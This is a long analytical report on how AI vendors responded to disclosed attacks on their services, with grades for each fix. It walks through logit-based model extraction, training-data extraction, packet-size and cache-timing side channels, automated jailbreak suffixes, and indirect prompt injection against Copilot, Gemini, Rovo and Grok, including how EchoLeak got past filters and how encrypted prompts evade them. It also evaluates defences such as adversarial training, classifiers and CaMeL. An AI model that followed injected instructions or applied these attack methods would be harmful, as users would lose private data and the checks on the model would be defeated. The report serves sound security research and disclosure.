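Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, had independently found the same flaw, and soon published an estimate of a model width that OpenAI wanted to keep secret in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and measured a width of between 4,600 and 4,650. Their best guess was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the measurement up.

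### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They notified vendors in December. They report that Google and then OpenAI limited customers' ability to use log-probabilities and logit bias in the same query.

An OpenAI customer wrote in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that since 3 March 2024 the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. An attacker could therefore no longer lift a token into the visible list and read its score. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, by 4 March customers could also see 20 log-probabilities instead of five. The longer list would have let the old attack work with fewer queries,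 but once the bias stopped affecting the list, an attacker could see only the 20 most likely tokens for a given prompt.

The attack remained possible because an attacker could still see which token the model chose. If a token needs a bias of 7 before the model picks it, its score was 7 below the leader's. The attacker can find that number by trying a bias, seeing whether the token wins, and halving the range each time. This takes about ten queries per score, whereas the original attack read four scores with one query. A better version, which tests many tokens at once, needs 3.7 queries per score. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the totals for one prompt are:

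- 25,000 queries with both features
- about 370,000 queries with the better method and no log-probabilities
- about 1,000,000 queries with simple halving

Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack costs a tenth as much when both features are available. By that estimate, the cost of extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have risen from about $2,000 to about $20,000 without both features.

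Finlayson and colleagues pointed out a limit to this protection. Once someone has paid to map the space in which a model's scores lie, reading the full scores for a new prompt takes only as many measurements as the model's width, and anyone can reuse a published map. But making the map is the expensive step, and the fix still protects the map, which is essentially the last layer that the original attack recovered.

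The fix barely earns the grade "class-level fix". A tenfold increase in cost is large for a big model, but it would have raised the cost of extracting ada's last layer only from $4 to about $40. Removing logit bias would have stopped every version of the attack known at the time. Anthropic had never offered the feature and was never vulnerable. OpenAI still describes it on a help page, with values from −100 to 100, and customers have uses for it, such as blocking unwanted words.

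Even the partial fix inconvenienced customers. The customer who described the change had used the bias to get log-probabilities for a fixed set of tokens, and asked for a way around the new behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues would have preferred to keep the leak, because customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly replaced its model. They too thought OpenAI had acted in response to Carlini and colleagues, so the researchers who reported the flaw aren't the only source for that claim.

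Zhang and colleagues later learned from the 20 visible scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 calculated their scores with 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

### ChatGPT's training data

In 2023, ChatGPT would sometimes output its training data if a user asked it to repeat one word forever. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe this attack on gpt-3.5-turbo in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. It worked on no other commercial model they tried. After repeating the word many times, the model stopped behaving like a chatbot and produced unrelated text, including a real email address and phone number.

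To check that this text wasn't made up, the researchers compared it with about ten terabytes of internet text. In their strongest test, over 5% of the output consisted of exact copies at least 50 tokens long. They recovered several megabytes of training data for about $200. Standard tests had suggested that ChatGPT almost never output training data, because its training as a chatbot hid what it had memorised.

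According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's own web post, Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else, and the team recognised the training data on 31 July. The team told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90-day wait.

OpenAI responded with a filter. In *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), Breitenbach and Wood, two security researchers at the file-storage company Dropbox, found that it rejected prompts that repeated a single token many times. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT also refused a request to repeat "poem". Breitenbach and Wood write in one place that the filter was working by the time the paper on the attack came out and in another that OpenAI added it afterwards. The private notice probably prompted the filter if it came before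 the paper, but the publicity may have done so if it came after.

The filter left an obvious gap. In January 2024 Breitenbach and Wood repeated phrases of two tokens instead of one and again got memorised text, this time from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One phrase produced parts of a software manual, and another produced a passage from the Book of Genesis. They reported this on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI was blocking repeated phrases too. (The same model may also have stayed open elsewhere. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* suggests that the copy of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud still responded to the attack.)

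Both changes are narrow fixes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had warned about such fixes in their post, which distinguishes an exploit, such as the repeated word, from the vulnerability behind it. A filter for repeated words is easy to build, but it leaves the memorized text in the model, and a different prompt may still extract it.

Later work supports the warning. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether four commercial models would reproduce published books. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best results were:

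| Model | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the companies. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case, since most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which suggests that a safeguard can limit how much text is extracted even when a jailbreak gets past it at first.

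Ahmed and colleagues reported their method to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025. All but xAI acknowledged the report. When the 90-day period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service by then, but companies regularly retire old models, and nothing connects the removal with the report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI therefore get "acknowledged only" and xAI gets "no response".

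### Conversations that leak through traffic and timing

Three other groups found that a stranger could learn about customers' conversations without breaking any encryption.

Encryption hides what a message says but not how long it is. Chatbots often send each token as it is generated, so someone watching the network can work out each token's length from the size of its packet. "You should see a doctor" appears as words of 3, 6, 3, 1 and 6 letters. Many sentences fit that pattern, but some are much more likely than others, and Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to guess the most likely one. In 2024 they reported accurately reconstructing 29% of an assistant's answers and identifying the topic of 55%. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were among the affected services.

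The team notified vendors before publishing. OpenAI and Cloudflare, an internet company that also hosts AI models, began padding their answers with a varying number of extra characters so that packet sizes no longer matched token lengths. The padding adds a few bytes to each packet.

In November 2025 Microsoft published a related attack, Whisper Leak, by its researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or. It uses a classifier to infer from the sizes and timing of packets whether a conversation is about a chosen topic, but it doesn't reconstruct any text. The topic in the tests was the legality of money laundering. Because the classifier uses the whole pattern of traffic, the attack can work even when a service sends several tokens together, which would defeat the earlier attack.

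McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models. For many of these, they estimated that an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of the conversations on a given topic with no false alarms, even if only one in 10,000 conversations was about it. A government could use this to find people who ask about a banned subject.

The researchers told the providers of the affected models, and Microsoft said that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft itself had made changes by the time of publication. OpenAI and Microsoft added a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral did something similar. Microsoft said it had checked that the change on Azure reduced the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk. Microsoft was testing its own product, but few other vendors have reported any retest.

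OpenAI's 2024 padding is best graded as a narrow fix, because an observer could still infer topics from its API traffic a year later. The 2025 padding is closer to a class-level fix, because it disguises packet sizes regardless of what the attacker wants to infer. But it leaves packet timing visible, and McDonald and Bar Or found that none of the three defences they tried removed the leak completely.

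Gu and colleagues at Stanford University studied how a service can leak information about one customer's prompts to another. To save computation, many providers store the work a model has done on the beginning of a prompt in a cache and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share this cache, an attacker can test a guess at the beginning of someone else's prompt by sending it and checking whether the answer starts unusually quickly.

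Response times vary for many reasons, so Gu and colleagues sent many requests, some with prompts that should have been in the cache and some with prompts that should not, and used a statistical test to compare the two sets of times. They audited 17 providers and found that seven, including OpenAI, shared a cache across all customers. They also inferred from the timing what type of neural network OpenAI used for one of its models, which the company had not disclosed.

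The researchers told the providers in October 2024 and gave them 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. A provider that did this gets the grade "class-level fix", because another company's prompts can no longer affect how fast an attacker's answer arrives. Such providers probably lost little of the cache's benefit, since most repeated prompts come from the same customer.

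### The hidden reasoning of language models

Vendors dismissed the first report in the reasoning-trace case, then apparently acted on a fuller one. Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Vendors hide this reasoning from customers, partly so that competitors can't train models on it. But they send an encrypted copy to the customer's software, and the software returns it with the next message.

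In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green reported two weaknesses in this arrangement to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programmes. Their replies appear in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026). OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings, and Green's scripts reached the company too late to change the outcome. Anthropic said it saw no security implications, though it might add a warning to its developer documentation.

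Green said Anthropic's decision was fine, except that it relied on developers to protect themselves. In the post, Green argued that providers should fix how they handle the encrypted copies before anyone found a harmful use for the flaw, but didn't claim a serious attack.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues published an attack on language-model services in August 2026, in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They had already sent their methods and results to the affected model providers, and to Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the team could no longer reproduce the attacks.

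Anthropic's response to the May report is graded "acknowledged only". OpenAI's doesn't fit the scale well, since the company replied but did not confirm the problem. For the later report, the evidence supports at most "narrow fix", because Panfilov and colleagues report no test of variants and don't say what the providers changed. But coincidence is unlikely, since the attack worked on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July and stopped working before the paper appeared in August.

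### Why vendors acted on these reports

Each flaw that vendors closed came from a specific feature that an engineer could identify and change without retraining a model. A bias setting changed a number that customers could see, a packet's size revealed a token's length, or two customers shared a cache. Tesla's speed-sign problem, by contrast, was in hardware that owners could not upgrade.

The attacks also threatened the vendors' own business. A model's width and hidden reasoning are trade secrets, and customers may leave if they learn that strangers can follow their conversations. Users can't control the size of an encrypted packet, so vendors couldn't leave the problem to them, whereas carmakers could argue that an attentive driver would correct the car's error.

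Neither condition seems to be enough alone. The vendors had a strong reason to stop models from reciting whole books, because it exposes them to copyright claims, but no setting makes a model forget a book. Green recommended a straightforward repair but could not point to a loss, and the two companies did not treat the report as a security matter until other researchers demonstrated a loss.

Some of the researchers worked for the vendors, and that close contact may also have helped. But it can't be the whole explanation, because university teams at Ben-Gurion and Stanford also got several companies to change their products.

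## Why do jailbreaks and prompt injection keep returning after each patch?

A patch usually blocks the wording or route that researchers reported but leaves the weakness in the model. Training teaches a model to refuse a request without removing the information needed to answer it, so a new jailbreak can still get an answer. Prompt injection persists because the model receives its user's instructions and text from other sources in one stream, and no vendor has found a reliable way to make it follow only the user's instructions. Security firms were still finding new attacks that worked on patched assistants in August 2026. A few defences do more than block known attacks, but vendors have published little about how well they work.

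### Automated jailbreaks

People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for a string of odd words and symbols that, when added to a forbidden request, made a model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that begins that way usually goes on to fulfil the request.

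The search needs access to a model's parameters, so the team ran it on small open models and then tried the resulting strings on commercial chatbots. When they tried several strings on each request, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of the forbidden requests, GPT-4 with nearly half, and Claude 2 with only 2.1%. Claude 2's low rate is limited evidence of a good defence, because the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so strings that worked on them were more likely to work on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's.

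The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI, gave the vendors little notice. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that they had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier in the week of publication. All three companies said they were working to counter such attacks, but none promised a complete fix. According to Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT*, many of the disclosed examples had already stopped working, but countless others remained. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told the Times that "you can create as many of these attacks as you want".

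Kolter demonstrated this live in a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023), where a string of this kind worked on ChatGPT at the first attempt, more than four months after the disclosure. Kolter thought that Anthropic had made Claude 2 more resistant and then extended the protection to the older Claude 1, but a little manual work still got past it. All three companies receive the grade "narrow fix", though Anthropic's change seems to have covered more than the published strings.

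Adding a second model to check the first doesn't remove the problem, because the attacker can fool that one too. Shortly before the talk, Meta had released Llama Guard, a model that judges whether a conversation is safe. Kolter's team attacked it the same day and found a string that made it rate a dangerous request as safe. (Meta had not designed it to withstand such attacks.)

### Prompt injection from Bing Chat to EchoLeak

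*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first account of indirect prompt injection. One target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page its user had open in the browser. Invisible text on that page could take control of the chatbot.

In April 2023, MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* said there was "no known fix". Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat conversations that year, but it was responding to disturbing answers the chatbot had given without any attacker's help.

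Greshake and colleagues also listed ways the attack might develop. Attackers could hide instructions in pictures, as the image-scaling attack did in 2025. They could encrypt the instructions to get them past a filter, or have the assistant copy them into its long-term memory so they outlasted the conversation. Researchers demonstrated the encryption and memory attacks on commercial assistants in 2026, so vendors had three years' warning.

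By 2025 Microsoft had added a filter for injected instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents. Aim Labs, a security firm's research team, then found EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make Copilot leak private data without the recipient clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past three defences in turn: the injection filter, a rule that removed suspicious links, and a list of approved web addresses. The list included a Microsoft service that could fetch outside addresses, and the attack sent the data out through that service. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Labs published it in June 2025, and nobody found evidence that criminals had used it.

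Two months later, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) described similar attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker sends the victim an email, calendar invitation or shared document containing instructions for Gemini, then waits for the victim to make an ordinary request, such as asking Gemini to read out new emails. The attacker needs only the victim's email address, and the researchers thought a recent graduate could prepare the attack in less than a day. In one demonstration, Gemini operated the shutters and boiler of a smart home.

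Google told WIRED that this research had led it to introduce new defences sooner, which is unusually direct evidence that a report changed a product. But in January 2026 the security firm Miggo reported that a calendar invitation could still make Gemini reveal details of private meetings, and Google repaired that flaw too.

| Product | Finder | Vendor told | Fixed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Aim Labs, security firm | January 2025 | May 2025 | narrow fix |
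| Gemini (invitations) | Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security firm SafeBreach | February 2025 | by August 2025 | narrow fix |
| Microsoft Copilot (CoSnitch) | Varonis, security firm | December 2025 | mid-August 2026 | narrow fix |
| Atlassian Rovo (RovoBlast) | Varonis, security firm | by August 2026 | by 10 August 2026 | narrow fix |
| Grok | Adversa, security firm | June 2026 | still open on 20 August 2026 | at most "acknowledged only" |

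### The flaws of 2026

Atlassian's Rovo is an assistant that searches a company's project records and connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that a crafted link could put an attacker's instructions into the session of any employee who clicked it. Rovo's own web-research tool could then send the company's data out. Varonis had described the same kind of link in Microsoft Copilot in January, seven months before it published the Rovo flaw. A patch at one company evidently does little to protect another that has made the same mistake.

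It may not do much for the same company either. The Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in August, CVE-2026-24301, also began with a link. (A CVE is a public identifier for a security flaw.) Varonis found it by asking Copilot why it refused some requests and using the explanations to work out Copilot's defences, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. A web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory, where they would survive a password change. Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity but took about eight months to fix it, several times as long as Google usually takes with Chrome. Microsoft did not explain what it had changed.

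In the Grok attack, the attacker puts encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them on a web page, and Grok decrypts and follows them when a user asks for a summary. A filter that checks the page beforehand finds only scrambled text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking users' data, although Adversa had given notice in June. The same method bypassed Gemini's safety rules. SC Media also mentioned an attack from that week in which Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft had patched after EchoLeak, leaked a password.

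Other cases that summer involved the software around the model. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* that one phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents inside a company's ChatGPT account. *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), a September notice about a chatbot module for the website software Drupal, warns that injected instructions could make the chatbot's output run as code in a visitor's browser. The module hadn't cleaned the output properly, which is an old kind of web flaw with a well-known remedy. The remedy is to treat everything the model produces as untrusted, so it works whatever the attacker writes.

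So far researchers have found most of these flaws before criminals did, but that may be changing. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents.

### Why filters miss new attacks

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. Its developer can put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it. But the markers and the warning are also text, and the model has only learned to give them more weight.

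A filter therefore has to recognise a malicious instruction by how it looks, and many malicious instructions look harmless. For example, an injected note might claim that company policy requires the assistant to delete a certain file after rescheduling a meeting. Nothing in the wording is suspicious, and in some companies the note could be genuine.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests had mainly used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, usually by having a language model propose new wordings and improve the ones that came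 closest to working.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | marks untrusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective instruction | 95% or more |
| Training (3) | trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | a separate model looks for attacks | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Secret checks (2) | tests the model in a way the attacker isn't supposed to know about | every case for one, 76% to 95% for the other |

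One of the training defences let through only 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. The filters included Model Armor, which Google sells to business customers, so the result covers a commercial product as well as research prototypes.

These tests favoured the attacker, because the search program received a filter's confidence score after each attempt and the team set no tight limit on computing power. Someone attacking a live service would get less feedback and might lose the account. But Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human participants, who had limited information about the defences. Against the same defences, the participants together succeeded in every scenario and the search program in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

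Few developers now claim they can solve the problem completely. Google DeepMind's researchers describe an academic consensus that better training alone can't fully solve it. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams on the web. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called it an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). If they are right, the useful measure of a defence is how much harder it makes attacks and how much it limits the damage from those that succeed.

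### Training Gemini on attacks

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed figures for a defence in a deployed product. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe using adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks paired with the right responses. They simulated conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email, and ran automated attacks to find injected text that made it leak private information. They then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore the injected text and carry on with the user's request.

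To test the result, they developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. In each test, the attacker tried to make Gemini send out the user's passport number, either by email or in a calendar event. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP and Actor-Critic produce attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of random-looking tokens.

| Way out | Attack method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
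|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. Training almost eliminated the random-looking attacks but was much less effective against attacks written in ordinary language. An attacker can choose the best method, so the worst case matters more than the average, and in the calendar test the worst case hardly changed. TAP took 2,160 queries to find its best attack in both tests on Gemini 2.5, down from 2,700 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0.

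When Shi and colleagues tested a new model with injected text they had developed against Gemini 2.0, the text's success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had tested it only with these old attacks.

Training worked better when combined with a warning to the model, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. With both, the worst calendar result fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the researchers note that such a warning is hard to use in a real product, since people often want an assistant to share their information, for example to book a flight.

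Even 6.2% is high if an attacker can target many people. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 6.2%, an attacker who emails 10 employees of a company has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who emails 50 has a 96% chance.

These tests covered only the model, and the public version of Gemini has further safeguards. The training is still only a "narrow fix", because it neither stopped the attack nor made it more expensive. Like the Gmail repair, the training drew on published research, since adversarial training and several of the attack methods came from earlier papers.

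### Classifiers, confirmations and blocked exits

Classifiers have done better against some jailbreaks than against prompt injection. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a pair of classifiers, one checking what users write and the other checking what the model answers, cut the success rate of its test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers required about 24% more computing power and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. In a public contest shortly afterwards, four people beat the classifiers on all eight levels. That May, Anthropic began using an improved version with Claude Opus 4 to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

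Based on Anthropic's own account, this counts as a "class-level fix" for these subjects. The approach suits them because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous however the user phrased the question, and a classifier can look for them in the answer. It is much less useful against prompt injection, where the harmful act may be something the assistant does routinely, such as sending an email or opening a file, and only the user knows which of these actions they wanted.

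Vendors therefore also make assistants ask the user before taking sensitive actions. In June 2025 Google said that Gemini would request confirmation for actions such as deleting a calendar event. Anthropic did the same in Claude for Chrome, which operates a web browser for its user. In Anthropic's tests, its full set of defences reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 23.6% to 11.2%. The company didn't publish a separate figure for the effect of confirmations.

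Confirmation prompts protect people only if they are switched on and the software checks that a person answered. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the security firm Manifold found a flaw in how Claude for Chrome starts its built-in tasks. The extension waits for a click but doesn't check that the click is real, so another browser extension can fake one and have Claude read the user's email. Manifold rated the flaw as critical when the user has turned on "Act without asking" mode, because the reading then happens silently. People who use an agent to save time have a reason to turn that mode on.

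A third option is to restrict where an assistant can send data. Google said in 2025 that Gemini doesn't load images from outside addresses, so it wasn't vulnerable to EchoLeak's way of getting data out. Such a rule works regardless of what the attacker writes, but it fails if the attacker can use a destination it still allows. EchoLeak sent data through an address that Microsoft trusted, and the Rovo attack used a research tool that was supposed to visit outside websites. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an assistant may send email at all, an injected instruction can put stolen data in a plausible-looking message.

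### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that the model will sometimes be misled by what it reads. It builds on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison and divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The other reads emails and web pages and pulls out the facts the program needs, but it can't use tools or change the steps.

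Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The first model plans to open the meeting notes, find Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add another step, but it could still replace Bob's address with the attacker's. So CaMeL also records where each piece of information came from, and checks those sources against rules before using a tool. One rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from an untrusted document unless the user agrees.

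CaMeL's protection comes from ordinary software, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says that in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL was far more secure than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request, with a fairly small loss of usefulness. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an assistant without it.

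The planning model never receives the untrusted text, so the design works poorly for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the text has to determine the steps. An attacker can still make the second model write a false summary. Somebody also has to write the rules, and strict rules would bring back the frequent confirmations that people switch off. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans are written in a form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance that a plan is safe. In a system of several agents, an injected instruction can pass from one agent to another through a shared database. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tries to solve this problem by extending the design.

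No major assistant is publicly known to use CaMeL in full, but part of the idea has reached a product. In December 2025 Google described the protections for a new agent in its Chrome browser. A separate model checks each action the agent proposes and can veto it. This model doesn't see the text of the web pages, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. Google said that Willison's idea and CaMeL had partly inspired the design. Based on that statement, the grade is "redesign", with credit shared among an independent programmer, a university and Google's own laboratory. Google didn't say in the announcement how often attacks still succeeded.

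## Why did companies leave so many published attacks unanswered?

Companies had little to respond to in most published attacks, because researchers had demonstrated them only on the researchers' own models, often with more access than an outsider gets. Some attacks did threaten products, but many people who build machine-learning systems had never heard of such attacks, and stopping them was seldom anyone's job. Researchers had told vendors such as Tesla and Amazon about attacks, but those companies had little to lose by waiting. Most of the evidence predates or excludes products built on language models, which are much easier to attack.

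### Did companies know about the attacks?

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a model developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity and 18 had more than 1,000 employees, so they should have been better informed than most. Yet only five said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their models. One security analyst, who worried more about phishing and ordinary malware, said the subject looked "futuristic".

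Some of these organisations were relying on protection that didn't exist. Many security analysts assumed that free toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had been hardened against these attacks, because large companies had released them. Some customers of online machine-learning services expected the provider to handle security.

The organisations also worried about different attacks from the ones researchers studied most. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten named poisoning and two named adversarial examples. But 52% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed were about evasion, the kind of attack that uses adversarial examples. In a famous case of poisoning, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016.

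Apruzzese and colleagues also summarise later surveys, which found little change. In 2021, many developers told Boenisch and colleagues that they had never thought about securing their models. In 2022, Grosse and others asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

Training in security may make people more concerned about attacks on models than training in machine learning does. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern was significantly linked to education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security, but not in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). This evidence is weak because the sample was small and the team ran six such tests. Neither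 security result would remain significant after a standard correction for repeated testing. The team also had Carnegie Mellon students try hacking exercises that involved poisoning a model's training data, and found that these were a good way to interest them in the subject.

Tesla, Mobileye, Amazon and Google all received private reports from researchers and left weaknesses in place. Ignorance can't explain cases like these, but it is a better explanation for companies that train models for their own use and never hear from a researcher.

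### Whose job was it to defend the model?

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues looked for reasons other than ignorance why practitioners left their models undefended. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each, asking how they learned new skills, how their teams worked and what kept them from defending their models. The researchers recruited participants on the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had a defence in place, only one tested models for these weaknesses before release, and none monitored them for attacks.

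Those who had heard of the attacks sometimes misunderstood them. One engineer's company let customers query its models online, so any customer could have tried adversarial examples, but the engineer believed that only someone who had broken into the company's servers could use them.

Responsibility for protecting models was unclear in most of these companies. When the interviewers asked whose job it was, several people, including one who said "It's not my problem, actually," named another department. The people who built models often didn't know how colleagues had collected the data, and they rarely worked with the security team.

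Companies also had to weigh defences against deadlines, budgets and accuracy. A data scientist at a defence contractor estimated that proper protection would take three or four expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another interviewee said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model, because errors cost it money. The defence contractor was the only employer with specialists in machine-learning security, and its data scientist reported seeing attacks "all the time". This suggests that companies hire specialists once they see attacks.

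These findings apply more to small teams than to the vendors that researchers usually contact. The interviewees were freelancers aged 23 to 37, and many of them forecast sales or prices, work that strangers have little reason to attack. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, have large security departments.

Even a company with the right experts may lose little when an attack succeeds. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a criminal who gets ransomware past a malware detector and extorts money from the customer who bought the detector. The maker usually loses very little because its contract or insurance covers the failure, and it may even earn money by helping the customer recover. The same reasoning fits Tesla, which left drivers to correct its cameras' mistakes.

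### How much access do attackers have?

Companies also had good reason to ignore attacks that nobody could carry out against them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the access research papers assume with the access companies give. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners filled in their questionnaire, which asked who could see the training data, query the model, see its outputs or read its parameters. They left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

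Only 4.1% of the practitioners reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and see the model's parameters, as a white-box evasion attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, reported that outsiders had the access needed for black-box evasion. But many black-box attacks also need many queries, so Grosse and colleagues compared how many queries companies allowed with how many published attacks needed.

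| Queries | Practitioners whose system allowed this many | Black-box evasion papers that needed this many | Model-extraction papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – | – |

Most companies that allowed queries set either a very low limit or none, while most evasion attacks needed a number in between. Papers on poisoning attacks also assumed that the attacker had extensive access. In 13 of 16 such papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more, but 72% of practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data. An attacker might still plant false data on public websites where a company collects its training data.

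Grosse and colleagues do not conclude that companies are safe. Each of the six kinds of attack they studied was possible against some companies in the sample, and a third of the companies were open to black-box evasion, which is a large share. The true figures may be higher, because practitioners could report only the routes they knew about. Practitioners' knowledge of AI security made no significant difference to how much access their companies gave. Companies probably decide how much access to give for commercial reasons, since a company that sells predictions has to let customers query the model.

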